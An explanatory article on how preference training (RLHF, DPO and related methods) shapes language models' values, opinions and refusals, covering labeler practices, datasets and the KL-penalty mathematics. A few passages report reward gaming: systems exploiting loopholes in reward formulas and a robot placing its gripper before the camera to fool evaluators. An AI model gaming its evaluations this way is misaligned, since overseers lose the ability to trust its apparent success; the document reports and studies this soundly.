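# How human preference training shapes language models' values, opinions and refusals, and what it grounds

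## How a text predictor is trained into an assistant

A large language model is a neural network that computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next in a given text. A token is a short word or a fragment of a longer one. Software generates text by picking a likely token, appending it and running the computation again. ChatGPT, Claude and other chatbots run on these models, but a model that has only learned to predict text makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further. Part of this training uses preference data, which consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt with one marked as better. People made these judgments at first, and other models now make many of them. The judgments affect a model's manners, but they can also alter which considerations weigh in its moral advice, what position it takes on a contested question, and which requests it declines.

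In the first stage, pretraining, the developer runs the model over a huge amount of text and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. The result is a base model. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that good prediction takes much more than grammar. A model needs some procedure for multiplication to continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, and it needs the rules of chess to continue the record of a chess game.

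### What a base model does with a question

On the web, a question in a forum thread is usually followed by an answer, but sometimes by a joke or a complaint, and a question in an exam paper is followed by another question. A base model learns all of these patterns, and nothing in its training favors the helpful one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes outputs from GPT-3, a base model that OpenAI had built two years earlier. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story assignments, none of which mentioned a frog. When asked what a list was for in a piece of code, it produced four multiple-choice options. The researchers chose these prompts to illustrate the problem. GPT-3 did answer the code question about half the time, so it had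 the ability, but a plain request did not reliably elicit it.

A base model can also write as more or less anyone. In an example from Marks and colleagues, a story begins with Linda asking her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants the same job. To continue the story well, the model has to keep track of what each of them wants and knows. Marks and colleagues call the characters a model can simulate personas, and these include real people, fictional people and fictional robots. A developer can get a crude assistant from a base model without further training by formatting the text as a dialogue, opening with some exchanges in which an "Assistant" behaves helpfully (one early setup used fourteen conversations), and letting the model write the Assistant's next line. The model is still only predicting text, but a helpful reply is now a likely continuation.

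### One prompt through the pipeline

After pretraining alone, a model asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old may well continue with more requests of the same kind. Fortune (2022) used this request to illustrate the trouble with GPT-3.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. A person writes a good answer to a request, such as five short sentences about astronauts, a very big rocket and footprints in the dust, and the developer trains the model to reproduce it. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but from a far smaller set of texts, each consisting of a request and a good answer. After thousands of these examples, the model answers requests by default, including ones that weren't among the examples.

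An example answer contains no information about the alternatives, though, so developers also collect comparisons. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to the same prompt, which differ because the software picks tokens partly at random. One answer describes astronauts hopping about like kangaroos. The other is accurate and mentions the Cold War and the lunar module, but most six-year-olds couldn't follow it. A labeler, whom the developer pays to judge answers, marks the first as better. The dataset then records the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected one, but not the reason for the choice. The labeler may have liked the kangaroos, the short words or the absence of politics, and it takes a great many other comparisons to tell these reasons apart.

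Preference optimization uses the comparisons to train the language model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first trains a separate network, the reward model, to give higher scores to the answers that labelers chose. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model as it was before this stage. A newer method, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reward model and raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. After either kind of training, the model more often explains the moon landing in the style of the kangaroo answer. It may also explain photosynthesis and the French Revolution that way, because the training changes parameters that the model uses for every prompt. This spillover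 makes the method practical, but it could also let judgments about tone or tact change a model's answers about abortion or taxes.

### Why developers wanted comparisons

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that works by trial and error, needs a reward, which is a number for how well the system did. In a video game, the reward can be the score. Nobody knows how to write a formula for how good an explanation is for a child, though most adults can quickly tell a good one from a bad one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) reports that when designers use an approximate formula, systems find loopholes that earn a high reward without accomplishing the task. Learning from human demonstrations avoids part of this problem, but a system that learns this way struggles to outdo the demonstrator, and people often do not demonstrate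 the behavior they would want from a machine.

Two groups of researchers independently introduced reinforcement learning from preferences in 2011. Later authors usually cite *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind on simulated robots and Atari games, as the start of modern RLHF. Labelers watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better clip in each pair. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such judgments, which took one person less than an hour. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the team also spent two hours writing a reward formula for the backflip by hand, but the robot trained on it flipped less elegantly. The post also describes an early failure in which a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its gripper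 between the object and the camera, fooling the evaluators into thinking it was grasping the object.

OpenAI researchers then applied the method to text, first to continue passages in a given style and write summaries, and in 2022 to respond to requests in general. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers and ranked four to nine outputs at a time. The team used about 13,000 prompts for SFT and 33,000 for the reward model, and called the finished models InstructGPT. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's output to that of the same-sized GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a few worked examples in its prompt. They also preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, such as summarizing, InstructGPT made up information 21% of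 the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

Some results were less welcome, such as excessive hedging. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict it and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this hedging came partly from their instructions to labelers to reward epistemic humility. If so, a sensible-sounding instruction helped produce an odd habit in the model several steps later.

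OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) argues that the process "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, because the further training used less than 2% of the compute and data that went into pretraining, which leaves little room to teach anything new. This is a reasonable argument about abilities, but a much weaker one for thinking that values and opinions stay the same. A base model can already write in favor of nearly any position, and very little training may be enough to change which position it takes by default.

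### How post-training looks in 2026

Developers now call all training after pretraining "post-training", and human comparisons are one part of it. Verma (2026) distinguishes three kinds of post-training in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book. Supervised fine-tuning teaches form, while preference tuning uses a learned judge to teach taste. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the judge is a program that runs a unit test on the model's code or checks its answer to a math problem against the known one.

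Olmo 3, a model family that the Allen Institute for AI publishes along with its training data, goes through all three stages in that order (*Olmo 3*, 2025). *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), an experiment that followed the Olmo recipe without the last stage, used 2.1 million SFT examples and 150,000 preference pairs. Other models are trained differently. *Represented but misread* (2026) tracks several open models from stage to stage, including Apertus 1.5, a Swiss model that goes through reinforcement learning before DPO and has a separate alignment stage at the end. It also tracks a version of Olmo 3 that goes straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, with no SFT. Finding out which stage gave a model some trait therefore requires looking at that model's own recipe.

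The preference data used to train language models no longer always comes from people. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) breaks Olmo 3's DPO data down into 125,000 pairs that come from a heuristic, 125,000 that a GPT model judged, and 10,000 pairs of longer conversations. People are still involved at Anthropic, whose *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference selection among the jobs that crowd workers do.

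The large companies also write down how they want their models to behave. Anthropic's post-training aims to instill the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution, and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which it uses as a target for both training and testing. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that even a very intelligent model needs more than a short instruction like "be helpful and safe". Such an instruction can be enough in mathematics, where success has an objective test, but intelligence alone does not settle how to trade one value against another. In one of the Spec's examples, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should simply help with the plan, and opening with ethical questions for the user to consider counts as a violation.

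Reasonable people could want the opposite, which is why it is worth writing down. But a specification does not train a model by itself. OpenAI concedes that training sometimes teaches behavior that conflicts with the Spec, and that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

### Values, opinions and refusals as behavior

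The tobacco case helps define some terms. A value, in the measurable sense, is a consideration that regularly influences a model's answers to questions of judgment. If a model puts the user's freedom to choose ahead of discouraging harmful products across many different requests, then respect for autonomy is one of its values. A stance is the position a single answer takes: support, neutral or oppose. An opinion is the stance that recurs when researchers ask the same question many times and in different words. A refusal is an answer that declines the request, and an over-refusal is one that declines a harmless request.

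Researchers can count the value judgments, opinions and refusals in a model's output. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers mark yes or no for whether an output expressed an opinion and whether it expressed a moral judgment. Anthropic tests Opus 5 on both harmful and benign requests, because a model that declined everything would get a perfect score on the harmful ones.

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they could not infer what a language model, a "big black box", believes, so they measured whether its statements were true. Marks and colleagues argue that attributing beliefs or values to the network itself may be a mistake. But they treat the Assistant as a character in the text the network writes, and argue that discussing its beliefs makes as much sense as discussing Linda's or David's. On their account, post-training refines this character. They say they are unsure how complete the account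 is, but the behavioral definitions do not depend on it.

Two questions remain. What does preference training change in a model's values, opinions and refusals that earlier training had not already set? And what does human feedback connect a model to that text alone does not?

Answers to the question about connection tend to use the word "grounding", which has at least three meanings. It can mean reference, which links the word "moon" to the moon. It can mean establishing mutual understanding in conversation, for example by finding out whether the child knows what a rocket is. It can also mean success in practice, which here would be the child coming to understand the moon landing. A labeler who compares two answers on a screen never meets the child. For most of their data, Ouyang and colleagues used prompts submitted by OpenAI's customers, and their labelers had to infer from the wording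 what each customer wanted.

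## Who gives the feedback and what it records

Labelers see and think much more than the finished pair of answers records. What a model can learn depends on what the developer asked them to judge and how much of their judgment the developer kept.

### One judgment, from the screen to the dataset

Ouyang and colleagues published screenshots of the software their labelers used for InstructGPT. In one example, the labeler reads several candidate summaries of a news article. They score each one from 1 to 7 for overall quality and answer yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it fails to follow the instruction, contains violent content, or gives harmful advice. On the next screen, the labeler ranks all the summaries from best to worst. The researchers encouraged ties when summaries were similar in quality.

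The researchers then broke each ranking into pairs, six for four answers and 36 for nine, and dropped the ties. The formula that trains the reward model uses only which answer in a pair ranked higher, so a pair counts the same whether the labeler scored the answers 7 and 2 or 5 and 4. A choice the labeler made after long hesitation also counts as much as an obvious one.

Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) produced a public dataset of comparisons called HH-RLHF (HH stands for helpful and harmless). Crowdworkers chatted with a model about anything they liked. At each of the model's turns, they saw two replies, picked one and carried on from there. A typical conversation yielded about four comparisons. Workers could also indicate how strong their preference was, but Anthropic used this only to discard the weakest preferences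 and weighted the rest equally.

For part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic had workers try to make the model say something harmful (red-teaming) and pick the *more* harmful of two replies, so that they could push the model further. Training then treats the other reply as the better one, though it may still be bad.

Neither company's software had a place to record reasons. Late in Anthropic's project, though, some workers could rewrite a reply, and the researchers stored the rewrite as better than the original. Comparing the two versions gives some idea of what the worker disliked, but rewriting affected less than 10% of the last batch of data.

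Neither company recorded what happened afterwards. The customer who wanted a summary never told the labeler whether it was useful. Anthropic's crowdworkers did judge answers to their own questions, but they had to pick a reply to continue the chat, so they couldn't try out any advice in it first.

### The rater's taste and the developer's rules

Labelers follow instructions when they record a preference, rather than relying only on personal taste. OpenAI told its labelers to favor answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless. For example, an answer should not assume that "the president" means the American one. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the answer should reject the premise, and saying that the matter is unclear counts as misleading. In borderline cases, labelers should consider which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant.

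These instructions come from the final evaluations, where labelers had to put truthfulness and harmlessness first for most tasks. When the same project collected its training data, labelers had to put helpfulness to the user first. Suppose a user asks for something risky, and one answer complies while the other declines. A labeler following the rules could favor the first answer in the training data and the second in the evaluation without changing their own views, so the ranking in such a case mostly reflects OpenAI's policy.

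OpenAI also chose its labelers partly for their agreement with its researchers. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers that the researchers had already judged, and the researchers aimed for at least 75% agreement on both.

Anthropic relied more on crowdworkers' intuition, mostly letting them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Its researchers hoped that data from a varied crowd would be as valuable as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. But the workers they kept on received longer instructions with worked examples. In one, a user asks how to introduce a new dog to the family cat, and a reply mentions a son named Cody who is good with animals. The instructions describe this reply as dishonest because an AI has no son. They also say that the assistant should politely refuse highly inappropriate requests. When a model trained on this data refuses a request, the refusal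 may therefore come from a rule Anthropic wrote and have little to do with what the workers themselves thought of the request.

A preference pair therefore reflects the rater's taste, the developer's rules and, if someone else wrote the prompt, the rater's guess about what that person wanted. Nobody can separate these influences by looking at the pair.

### Who the raters were and how often they agreed

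OpenAI hired its roughly 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Nineteen of them answered an anonymous survey, so each person accounts for about five percentage points in the results. Of the respondents, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree.

Anthropic's crowdworkers lived in the United States, and most came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Of the 115 covered by a demographic table, 82% were white and 2% were 65 or older. The researchers found that about 20 people had produced some 80% of the data. They then decided which workers to keep, mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, and didn't check whether the workers' choices were good.

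OpenAI's labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time on two-way choices, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips. A separate group who never took the screening test agreed slightly more often, at 77.3%, so screening probably didn't inflate the first figure. If all the labelers shared one underlying preference and disagreed only because of occasional mistakes, 72.6% agreement would mean that each made a mistake about one time in six. The same rate could also result from a minority who consistently want something else, and we can't distinguish these cases from the agreement rate alone.

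Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers' choices about 63% of the time, which they called poor. The two companies' figures aren't directly comparable, because one measures agreement among labelers and the other measures agreement between workers and researchers. Open-ended conversations are also harder to judge. When Anthropic had workers review each other's conversations, those who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, so dismissing people for low agreement would have removed some of the workers who raised these topics.

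Some of the disagreement comes from asking for a single verdict. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference, but 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged the two separately. This suggests that people can see the same merits and faults in two answers and still weigh them differently. How much safety should count against helpfulness is a question of values, and an overall preference doesn't record how each rater answered it.

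### What the pairs contain

Raters' values can reach a model through their choices only if the answers they choose between differ in values. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) tried to identify the values in preference data. They drew up seven categories from the academic literature on human values, and five researchers used them to label 6,501 texts from HH-RLHF by hand. Their labels matched well on a test batch of 200 texts (0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

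| Value | What the user asks or says in an example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | Where is the closest place to get a flu shot? | 36.96% |
| Wisdom and knowledge | Which branch of the military is the largest? | 30.75% |
| Duty and accountability | I want to rob my dentist | 9.52% |
| Civility and tolerance | A request for insults about Latinos | 7.61% |
| Empathy and helpfulness | Can you help me be more comfortable around people? | 6.09% |
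| Well-being and peace | What is the fastest way to lose ten pounds? | 5.94% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | Why can't I hit my dog? | 3.12% |

About two thirds of the texts fall into the top two categories, which Obi and colleagues group as "information-utility" values. They worry that a model trained on so few examples about justice will handle such questions badly. But the examples suggest that the label often depends on what the user asked. A question about flu shots, for instance, counts as information seeking whatever the assistant replies. The shares therefore reflect what the conversations were about more than which values were preferred.

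Obi and colleagues also trained a classifier on their labels and ran it on all of HH-RLHF to compare the chosen texts with the rejected ones. It assigned 33.84% of the chosen texts and 33.71% of the rejected ones to wisdom and knowledge, and 1.76% of each to justice and rights. These similar shares are weak evidence that the raters' choices had nothing to do with values, because the two texts in a pair contain the same conversation up to the last reply, and the classifier processed at most 128 tokens, or roughly a hundred words. A longer conversation may have been cut off before the reply that the rater was judging, in which case the classifier labeled the same text twice.

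*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence because it looked at the positions the answers take. It found that in HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, another popular dataset, the chosen and rejected answers often differ only in style or tone. For example, if a user asks whether to restrict immigration and both answers are neutral, a labeler can only reward the clearer one. The paper calls the difference in values between the two answers the value gap, and it attributes to a small gap the fact that preference optimization changed the trained models' stances so little.

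In InstructGPT's reward model data, labelers marked only 7.7% of the prompts as asking for opinionated content and 1.1% as asking for a moral judgment, so most of the comparisons contain no direct information about anyone's politics. They could still affect a model's stances indirectly, if training on one subject changes its answers on another.

Obi and colleagues also found chosen answers that no developer would want. In one, a user asks how to make society less beneficial to women, and the assistant suggests changing the definition of a woman and using the word "Wombo" instead. Obi and colleagues treat this response as one that somebody selected as suitable. But in the red-teaming task, a worker may have marked the *other* reply as more harmful, so that this one was chosen by default.

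### Labels without people

Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so a model now judges the answers in many datasets. *DRIFT* (2025) reports that GPT-4 scored the answers in UltraFeedback, and contrasts this with learning from the dissatisfaction users show during real conversations. People still influence a model's judgments indirectly, because they shaped the model during its own training and wrote the criteria it applies.

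Anthropic researchers introduced a version of this in 2022, called Constitutional AI. The developer gives a model two answers and a written principle and asks which answer fits the principle better, instead of asking a crowdworker which is less harmful. This makes the developer's policy explicit, because anyone can read the principle. The judgments still depend partly on taste, since principles are vague and the model has to interpret them.

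The makers of Olmo 3 went further and used no judge for many of their pairs. They had good answers from other models, but training Olmo to imitate them had stopped helping, so they paired these answers with worse ones and used preference optimization. *Olmo 3* explains the idea behind this, known as delta learning, which is that a pair's usefulness depends mainly on how much better one answer is than the other, and much less on how good either of them is. In the pairs that *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* describes, every chosen answer comes from Qwen3-32B, a Chinese model with 32 billion parameters, and every rejected answer comes from a model in the same family with 0.6 billion.

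This shortcut works because the larger model is nearly always more competent. But such a dataset doesn't record anyone's preference, despite having "preference" in its name, and no person or model has checked how else the two models differ. If the larger model also flatters users more, or hedges more on politics, the training rewards that too.

Outsiders can't easily find out how much commercial laboratories still rely on people. OpenAI reported its labelers' ages and nationalities for InstructGPT. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers set values and collect data, found no further information about annotators for GPT-4 or later work. Anthropic's list of crowd-work jobs for Claude Opus 5 includes preference selection, but doesn't give the share of labels that people provide. Olmo 3's data is published, so anyone can calculate that share.

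### Asking more people

Other researchers have tried to collect feedback from a broader public and to keep more of what the usual procedure discards. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants first described their values and how they thought an AI should behave. Then they held conversations with 21 models and rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100, so the data show how strongly participants felt. Participants got no guidelines about what makes a good answer, so PRISM reflects people's own preferences more closely than InstructGPT's data does.

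Ordinary chat rarely touches on values, so Kirk and colleagues asked each participant for two conversations about something important to them, two about something controversial, and two about anything. This changed what people talked about, but when Bhatia and colleagues later reused the prompts, they found that many were still purely factual, such as a request to explain the causes of global warming.

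Participants largely agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of these qualities at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They rated value alignment itself at 54 on average, with answers spread widely above and below that. The preferences they stated in the survey correlated only weakly with the reasons they gave for their choices after a conversation. Kirk and colleagues suspect that the design of the task may explain some of this weak correlation, but it is still a reason not to treat someone's choices as a summary of their principles.

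PRISM's sample is broad but not representative of the world. All the participants spoke English, and they were disproportionately white, Western and educated. *PRISM-X* (2026) notes that the British and American groups had 300 people each and matched their country's census on age, gender and ethnicity. Those two countries therefore supplied 40% of the participants. *PRISM-X* uses the data to study models tailored to individual users, and says few other datasets are suitable for this.

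Recruiting more raters does not solve another problem, which is that models' answers vary less than people's preferences. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, by Zhang, Milli and colleagues at Meta (2025), surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with a nationally representative sample in each country. Participants saw everyday requests with four possible answers. Three were written to differ in values, for example by leaning traditional or secular, and the fourth was the default answer of Meta's Llama model. People's choices varied widely in every country. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 leading models, and in English nearly all the answers were secular and focused on self-expression. They calculated that this range covered only 41% of individual people's preferences. The main analysis leaves out the times when someone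 picked Llama's default answer, so the figure is not the share of people whom chatbots satisfy.

Raters often can't express what they want in preference data because they can only choose among the answers they are shown. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model only writes secular answers, a religious rater has to choose between two of them, and the dataset won't record the difference in preference. Among typical sets of four answers from one model, 60 to 80% had no traditional answer, or none emphasizing security over self-expression.

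Zhang and colleagues got more varied answers by asking one model to write four responses that "represent diverse values", instead of drawing four answers independently. The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%. To test whether this mattered for training, they took PRISM's prompts and had GPT-4o pick the answer closer to a given value, such as traditional or secular. Models fine-tuned on PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models, hardly moved toward the value. Models fine-tuned on the varied answers from a single model beat their original versions in roughly 70 to 90% of comparisons. GPT-4o also judged the results. It makes mistakes, but it was the judge in every condition, so the difference comes from the answers used for training.

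Zhang and colleagues used this method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from the same five countries, and compared it with the two older datasets.

| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Reasons in the rater's words | None | One comment per conversation | For 44% of comparisons |
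| Raters per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

The last row matters for studying disagreement. When each prompt has only one rater, the dataset records only that person's opinion, so a prompt that divides people looks the same as one they agree on.

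## How comparisons become a reward and change a model's answers

Suppose a user is offered a better job in another city but has elderly parents at home, and asks a chatbot what to do. Answer A advises taking the job, and answer B advises staying near the parents. A developer shows both answers to 100 raters, and 60 choose A. Training turns this result into a score for each answer, then uses the scores to change how often the model gives each kind of advice. The scores can preserve the 60/40 split exactly, but the model's advice usually won't, and under common settings the model could end up advising the user to take the job 98% of the time.

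### From votes to scores

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a reward, r, and that the gap between two rewards determines how many people prefer one answer to the other:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 between the two rewards gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of −2 gives 12%. The gap that matches a set of votes is the natural logarithm of the odds. Sixty votes to 40 are odds of 1.5 to 1, so the gap is ln 1.5, or 0.405. Adding 10 to both rewards would leave the prediction unchanged, so a reward is meaningful only relative to the reward of another answer to the same prompt.

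The network that computes r often starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization*, developers add a final layer that outputs a single number. They then adjust the network to lower its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the raters' choices. For each pair,

loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

In the job example, a gap of 0.405 gives a loss of 0.51 for each of the 60 votes for A and 0.92 for each of the 40 votes for B, an average of 0.673. The average would be 0.693 with no gap, and 0.927 with a gap of 2, because each vote for B would then produce a large loss. The average is lowest at a gap of exactly 0.405, so with enough votes on a pair, the gap between the rewards reflects how divided the raters were.

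However, most datasets have only one vote per pair. With a single vote, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so the pair by itself would push the reward model toward treating the choice as unanimous. The gap stays modest only if similar pairs have the opposite verdict or the developer stops training early. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) warn in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that reward models typically overfit, matching the particular votes in their dataset too closely.

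Bradley–Terry also makes a substantive assumption about people. If 60% of raters prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to some third answer C, the formula requires 69% to prefer A to C. Real groups don't have to be this consistent. And the gap is 0.405 whether the 40 dissenters clicked carelessly or have elderly parents themselves. (When raters want different things, the fitted rewards behave somewhat like a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how they fare against all the others.)

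### The penalty for leaving the starting model

The next step is to train the language model to write answers that earn a high reward. If reward were all that counted, the best policy would be to give the highest-scoring answer every time. Xiao and colleagues point out that even a 51% majority would then get its way in 100% of the model's answers. The model could also drift into strange text that the reward model happens to score highly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty, and train the model to maximize

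average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref is the same probability under the reference model, usually the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. The KL divergence measures how far apart the two are, and is zero if the models are identical. It can be estimated by averaging the logarithm of π/π_ref over answers sampled from the model in training. The number β sets how heavily training penalizes moving away from the reference model.

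If the reference model recommends the job half the time, moving to 98% raises the average reward by about 0.20 and produces a KL divergence of about 0.61. With β = 1, the penalty is about three times the gain in reward, so the move lowers the total objective, which is reward minus penalty. With β = 0.1, the penalty is only about 0.06, so the move raises the objective.

The best possible compromise has an exact formula:

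π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* treats this as updating beliefs on evidence. The reference model is the prior belief, the reward is the evidence, and a small β gives the evidence more weight.

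### What happens to a 60/40 split

In the example of the two pieces of job advice, 60% of raters preferred answer A, so the formula multiplies the starting odds of answer A by 1.5 to the power of 1/β. That factor is 1.5 when β = 1 and about 58 when β = 0.1. The table shows how often the trained model would then give answer A.

| Reference model gives A | β = 1 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
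| 50% of the time | 60% | 79% | 98% |
| 20% of the time | 27% | 49% | 94% |
| 1% of the time | 1.5% | 4% | 37% |

In the first row, the raters and the reference model are the same in every column. As β falls and the penalty weakens, the model goes from giving the answer most raters prefer a modest majority of the time to giving it almost always. At β = 1 the model reproduces the raters' split, but only because it started at 50/50.

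The first column shows how much the starting model matters. If the reference model usually advises staying near the parents, the trained model still does so nearly three times out of four at β = 1, although most raters preferred the other answer. A β of about 0.23 would raise that answer from 20% to 60%. But this value depends on both the starting odds and the reward gap, so other questions would need different values, and a developer normally sets one β for all of them.

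If the raters split evenly, there is no reward gap, so a model that started at 20/80 stays at 20/80 whatever the value of β. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) prove this for any answers with equal rewards. Preference optimization in its ideal form therefore preserves the reference model's leaning on questions where the public is evenly divided.

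Developers often use values of β much smaller than 0.1. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as common, and calculate that a reward difference of 0.1 would then make the better answer more than 10^43 times as probable as an alternative that was equally likely before training. The strength of the penalty also depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a β of 0.1 can be a weak penalty with one reward model and a strong one with another.

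### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the trained model virtually ignores what a minority of raters want. They describe two causes, and the table shows both. One is a small β. In their example, the answer preferred by a 70% majority is given more than 99% of the time at β = 0.1. The other is a lopsided reference model, as in the bottom row, which can make the trained model neglect even the majority's view. Either can happen without any mistake in the reward model. Xiao and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that language models often put over 99% of their probability on the dominant opinion.

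Xiao and colleagues tested how lopsided reference models are by having two open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, write two answers to each of a large set of prompts. They then calculated how the reference model's probability was divided between the two answers. Usually one answer had nearly all of it, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that length is part of the cause, because each additional token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below 1.

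This is weaker evidence about opinions than it might seem, because the probability of one exact text is very different from the probability of a stance. A model can recommend the job in many wordings. A long and a short answer with the same advice could also come out at 99 to 1. To find out whether a minority view has disappeared, researchers have to sample many answers and count the positions in them.

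To remedy this, Xiao and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with a bonus for varied answers, which in theory reproduces the 60/40 split from any starting point. In practice, the simplest version ruined the smaller model's writing. Its perplexity, a measure on which fluent text scores low, was 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard RLHF. One sample from the larger model repeated the word "thank" hundreds of times. A second version applies the bonus only to answers to which the reference model assigns a reasonably high probability, and keeps the KL penalty for the rest. It reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29% for Llama and 41% for OPT. The KL penalty therefore helps keep the text fluent, but it also carries over the reference model's opinions.

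A model should not always match the raters' split. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of people believe, which a model certainly should not repeat half the time. Xiao and colleagues accept this and want matching only where there is no single correct answer. Even there, I think the case for matching is incomplete when users want advice, because someone who asks about the job once gets one answer. A model that matched the raters would tell six users in ten to go and four to stay, and which answer a user got would depend partly on chance. An answer that explained both considerations might serve all ten better, but raters who see only A and B can't choose it.

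### DPO and the other training algorithms

Direct preference optimization (DPO) follows from the formula for the best compromise. Rafailov and colleagues solved it for the reward:

r(x,y) = β ln(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β ln Z(x)

Computing Z(x) would require adding up a term for every possible answer, which is impractical. But Bradley–Terry uses only the gap between two rewards for the same prompt, and Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. Substituting the gap into the reward model's loss gives

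DPO loss = −ln σ( β ln[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − β ln[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)] )

Here the change in the language model's probabilities serves as the reward. In the table's second row with β = 1, for example, A goes from 20% to 27% and B from 80% to 73%. This multiplies A's probability by 1.36 and B's by 0.91. The ratio of these factors is 1.5, and its logarithm is 0.405, the same gap as before.

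DPO has the same ideal solution as RLHF, so everything in the table applies to it too. It also has the problem of single votes, because one uncontested pair pushes the two answers' probabilities apart without limit. DPO's loss depends only on the chosen answer's gain relative to the rejected one, so it can fall even when both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected one loses more. The lost probability goes to answers that no rater compared.

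Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older method, trains the model on the reward model's scores minus the penalty. Another network predicts each answer's score. Training makes an answer's tokens more probable if it scored higher than predicted and less probable if it scored lower. "Proximal" refers to a limit on how much a single update can change the model.

GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, doesn't use the predicting network. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Developers often use GRPO for mathematics. GX-Chen and colleagues note that its usual way of estimating the penalty may accidentally compute the KL divergence in the opposite direction, which has a different ideal solution. The table's exact figures wouldn't apply in that case, but the researchers show that a weak penalty can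 concentrate the answers with either direction of the divergence.

SimPO, or simple preference optimization, learns from pairs as DPO does but, as *RainbowPO* (2024) notes, uses no reference model. Its reward for an answer is the average log-probability per token under the model being trained, and training aims to make the chosen answer's reward exceed the rejected one's by a set margin. Averaging matters because long answers have low total probabilities. *SimPO* (2024) reports that, in tests, a version without averaging learned poorly from pairs in which the better answer was shorter, and its rewards rose with length. Without a reference model, SimPO's loss has no term that pulls the model back toward its old opinions. The starting model still matters, since training begins there and may not change it much.

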